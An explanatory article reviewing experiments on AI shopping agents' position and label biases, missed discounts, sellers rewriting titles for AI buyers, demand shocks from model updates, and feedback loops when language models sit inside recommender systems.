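The shop displays eight products of one kind in two rows of four. The researchers copied the listings from Amazon for eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent receives a picture of the page and an instruction to buy something that would suit a typical person. It explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart.

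For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomizing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Better products were therefore no more likely than others to be in the top row, so any advantage of the top row must come from its position.

Allouah and colleagues then fitted a conditional logit model, which has the same form as Raval's model of the Buy Box. Each product j gets a score

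Uⱼ = pⱼ + lⱼ + b₁ ln(priceⱼ) + b₂ ratingⱼ + b₃ ln(reviewsⱼ) + θⱼ

where pⱼ and lⱼ are the effects of its position and labels, and θⱼ covers everything else about it, such as the brand. As in Raval's model, the probability that the agent buys the product is e^(Uⱼ) divided by the sum of the same term over all eight products.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for being in the top row instead of the bottom row is 1.224, so moving a product up multiplies its odds of being bought by e^1.224, or 3.4. If the agent buys a product 10 per cent of the time from the bottom row, its odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. In the top row its odds are 0.378, a probability of 27 per cent, provided the other seven scores stay the same. The table converts the main coefficients the same way.

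| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4: odds multiplied by | GPT-4.1: odds multiplied by | Gemini 2.5 Flash: odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| First column instead of fourth | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Second column instead of fourth | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "Sponsored" label | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Overall Pick" label | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

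All three models favour the top row, but they differ on the columns, so no single place on the page is best for every agent. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller who moved up a row could raise the price by 113 per cent and still sell as often. With Gemini, the seller could raise it by only 17 per cent.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference to position bias in Claude and GPT-4.1 and only partly reduced it in Gemini. Order also mattered when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, so the bias doesn't depend on how the models read a picture. For Claude, the odds of choosing the first item on the list were 7.5 times the odds of choosing the last.

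### Different favourites and missed bargains

In another test, the researchers shuffled only the positions of the listings, 1,000 times per category. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45 per cent of the runs for fitness watches, compared with about 25 per cent for each of the other two models. Some products, such as the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers, never sold. If every customer let one of these models shop for them, the choice of AI company would largely determine which watch sold best.

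The agents also missed some obvious bargains. Allouah and colleagues displayed eight identical products, with one priced 1 per cent below the rest. Random choice would miss the bargain 87.5 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, missed it 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 0.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. But when one product instead had a rating 0.1 higher than the others, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7 per cent of runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it.

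In their explanations, some agents treated all the products as identical, while others noticed the lower price but attributed it to a pricing error or said they preferred the standard price. A customer loses little by missing a 1 per cent discount, but it matters more to a seller who cut the price to win orders, because the cut wins no extra orders from an agent that overlooks it. The three newer models almost never missed a 10 per cent discount.

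### Rewriting titles for AI buyers

Sellers can adapt to an AI buyer as publishers adapted to Facebook's ranking. Allouah and colleagues picked one product in each category at random and told GPT-4.1 to rewrite its title without inventing features. They compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it.

The average gain in market share was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In six of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, the gain was between 9 and almost 24 points. In the rest it was not statistically significant, but the test could easily miss modest gains. With 200 purchases each time, a product that starts with a fifth of the market has to gain roughly 8 points to pass the usual threshold for significance.

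One desk mat gained 21.8 points of market share with GPT-4.1 as the buyer after its title became shorter and mentioned the size, material and waterproofing earlier. The same change added 5.3 points with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini, so sellers may have to write titles for a particular model.

GPT-4.1 wrote the new title using sales figures from the first 200 purchases. Real sellers could produce similar figures by paying to run the buyer's model on a copy of the page, which they can't do with Amazon's private ranking. But only one seller's title was rewritten in the test. Every point of market share that seller gained came from a rival, so if all eight sellers did the same, much of the gain might cancel out.

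### What happened when Google replaced a model

Allouah and colleagues ran their first tests on a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. While they were writing the paper, Google replaced the preview with the final release. They then repeated some of the tests on the final release, keeping every listing the same and shuffling only the positions.

The bestseller changed in several categories. Sunmory replaced Torchstar in office lamps, and Angel Soft replaced Cottonelle in toilet paper. The Fitbit Versa lost 25.1 percentage points of market share, a Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6 and an MROCO mouse pad lost 16.5.

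The preview's slight preference for the bottom row became a strong preference for the top row in the final release, as the top-row coefficient went from −0.071 to +0.586. A product in the top row was 7 per cent less likely to sell than an identical one directly below it with the preview, and 80 per cent more likely with the final release. If all eight products had been identical, the top row's share of purchases would have risen from 48 to 64 per cent.

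This change in position bias can't explain why brands gained or lost, because the shuffling put every brand in each position about equally often. The final release must also have weighed the products themselves differently.

A model's choices can also change while its name stays the same. When the researchers repeated their main experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash in late September 2025, its top-row coefficient was 0.659, up from 0.344 in early August. They found no significant drift in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 over the same period.

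To a seller, such an update looks like a sudden change in demand. Human tastes usually shift gradually because people change their minds at different times, but a new model changes the choices of everyone who uses it on the same day. The size of the shock depends on how many shoppers let an agent choose for them. In an invented example, 1,000 people a day buy a lamp, and 20 per cent of those who choose for themselves pick one brand. An agent chose that brand 30 per cent of the time before an update and 5 per cent afterwards.

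| Buyers who use the agent | Daily sales before the update | Daily sales after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 201 | 198.5 | −1% |
| 10% | 210 | 185 | −12% |
| 50% | 250 | 125 | −50% |

A lamp's sales can fall because another company changed the model behind a shopping agent, even though the seller and the marketplace did nothing to cause it. Shoppers search for lamps as often as before, and the lamp appears in as many results, but a smaller share of those appearances leads to an order. The marketplace won't find the cause in its own log of software changes. It could identify the cause if it recorded which orders came from which agent, because sales to people who choose for themselves would have stayed level.

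### Limits of the mock shop

ACES leaves out much of real shopping. All the information an agent needs is on one page of eight products, with no detail pages to open. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have prevented some of the errors.

Most customers also say more about what they want. When GPT-4.1 was told that the customer was price-sensitive, its price coefficient went from −1.6 to −9.2 and the "Overall Pick" label lost almost all its effect. Position still mattered, but less. The market shares above therefore apply best to customers who ask only for "a good stapler".

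Allouah and colleagues also did not test people for comparison, but *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested people alongside 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. People's choices shifted by 4 percentage points when the order of products changed, by 5 when a product had a better rating, and by 9.4 when it had a lower price. The same kinds of change shifted some models' choices by more than 90 points.

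### Newer models

The ACES team later repeated its tests on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, reports that position effects still differed between models and that a "Sponsored" label still made a sale less likely.

Other tests from 2026 are consistent with these findings. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which converts the effect of marketing cues on AI shoppers into prices, found a strong bias towards the first option. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a McGill University test of eight models in which looking up product details carried an artificial cost. With vague instructions, the agents were less likely to choose the lowest unit price. This suggests that adding detail pages to the mock shop might not improve the agents' choices.

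Models from the same company can also favour different products. *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026) tested three Claude models on the same 20 products, with 1,980 choices in all, and the models never agreed on the top product. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models in 6,156 shopping runs, and only Claude Opus never bought the obviously fake deal. A customer whose agent switches to a different model may therefore get a different product and different protection against fraud.

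### Evidence from live services

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz tested four working agents with 1,270 requests and published the results in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds*, an agent's choice matched at least one other agent's 73 per cent of the time, and all four agreed in nearly a quarter of cases. If each agent named one product per request, these figures imply that any two agents agreed less often, on average between about 40 and 57 per cent of the time.

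The test also confirms that a specific request strongly affects what the agents choose. When asked to choose between two hair stylers, they picked the cheaper Shark over the Dyson in 91 per cent of runs, but when the customer wanted to use the styler every day, they picked the Dyson in 88 per cent. Small discounts again had little effect. When a cheaper seller competed with a more trusted one, a discount below 10 per cent did not change the choice.

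The closest parallel to the Gemini update in live use is the release of ChatGPT 5.6. In shopping mode, ChatGPT can find products by searching the web or reading feeds, which are structured lists of products and prices. Profound's *ChatGPT 5.6 has transformed Shopping mode* reports that use of these feeds rose about 6.5-fold after the release and overtook web search. Southern's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (2026) reports that some shops' visibility also changed. Profound sells tools for tracking companies' visibility in AI answers, so it benefits if such changes seem important. Its data also cover only where ChatGPT finds products, not how many sales any shop gained or lost.

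Publishers have seen similar abrupt changes. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reported that ChatGPT's citations of some major publishers fell by up to 90 per cent while their Google rankings stayed stable. In October 2026 several analytics datasets also showed a sharp drop in visits from ChatGPT. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem*, reported that analysts traced this drop to links that opened without the tags that identify where a visitor came from. The sites may have lost only this tracking data, as Meta's advertisers did after Apple's tracking rule.

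For now, most sellers would barely notice a shock from a model update. Visits to American retail websites from AI tools rose by 693 per cent in the 2025 holiday season, but Guo and colleagues note that the base was modest. ResponseSource's *Where ChatGPT already works in online shopping* analysed 973 shopping sites and found that ChatGPT's role was still limited, though larger for complex products. For most shops, the 1 per cent row in the table above is probably a better guide than the 50 per cent row.

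### How agents' purchases enter the loop

An agent's purchases go into the same sales log as human shoppers' purchases. If GPT-4.1 buys one of two equally good lamps 2.8 times as often because that lamp is in the top row, a recommender trained on those sales may score it as better and keep it there, for human shoppers too. After a model update, the same recommender would start learning the new model's buying patterns. Allouah and colleagues did not test this, because they did not retrain the shop's ranking.

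Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, did simulate repeated retraining, with a language model inside the recommender itself. They tested three published designs:

- LLMRec has a language model write a profile of each user from past behaviour and turns the profile into part of the user's vector.
- Cold-Item Aug has a language model guess which of two items without any recorded interactions a user would prefer, and adds the guess to the training data as though the user had chosen the item.
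- A-LLMRec has a language model write the list of recommendations.

The simulation starts from real records of film ratings, Amazon book purchases and activity on the review site Yelp. It divides the later part of each record into five periods. In each period, a user receives as many recommendations as the items they actually consumed. The simulation logs all the recommended items as consumed, and the recommender system retrains on the enlarged log.

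In the film data, where users had stated their own details, the generated profiles gave the wrong occupation for 93 per cent of users, the wrong age for 74 per cent and the wrong gender for 25 per cent. The language model called many people film critics, an occupation that was not in the dataset. When it received the same history a second time, it changed its answer about age for 21 per cent of users. The basic mistake is to treat these guesses as data, since nobody could reliably work out a person's job from the films they have rated.

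Such a guess can affect later training even if nobody saves the profile. Suppose the model wrongly labels a nurse who likes a few serious dramas as a film critic. The recommender offers her festival prizewinners, and the simulation records that she watched them. The next model then trains on a log in which her viewing looks like a film critic's.

A-LLMRec also recommended things that do not exist, such as a restaurant called "BistroChili's". Invented items made up 4 per cent of its recommendations for films, 7 per cent for books and 13 per cent for Yelp. On all three datasets, LLMRec and Cold-Item Aug favoured popular items more than users' own choices did, and popularity bias generally grew over the five periods. A-LLMRec did not increase popularity bias at first, perhaps because some of its recommendations were invented items that nobody had chosen.

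Most errors in the profiles persisted without growing much. The error rate for occupation stayed above 93 per cent. The share of film users whom the model labelled male rose only from 85.9 to 86.8 per cent, which is weak evidence of amplification. The clearest decline was in A-LLMRec's recall, the share of users' real choices that it recommended, which fell by up to 6 per cent on the film data between the first and last periods.

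Park and colleagues also ran a version in which half of the new log entries were users' real choices. Recall rose by 24 per cent instead of falling. The errors and popularity bias remained but were generally weaker.

Park and colleagues also examined which item in a user's history A-LLMRec weighted most heavily when making a recommendation. When only recommended items entered the log, the top item was one the system had added itself for 86 to 92 per cent of users. When half the new entries were real, the figure was 45 to 65 per cent. They interpret this as the system reinforcing its own signals. But a system that gave most weight to recent items would show much the same fall, because half of the recent items would then be real.

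The fully automatic version is a stress test, since real users don't accept every recommendation. The invented items came from OPT-6.7B, a small, old language model, so a current one might invent far fewer. The profile errors are less likely to be specific to one model. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, and when Park and colleagues replaced it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen3-14B, both also produced occupations that were not on the list.

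If a shop's log must contain real human choices to stay accurate, the shop has to know which orders came from people. An agent that shops through a customer's own account and browser may leave a record that looks just like the customer's.
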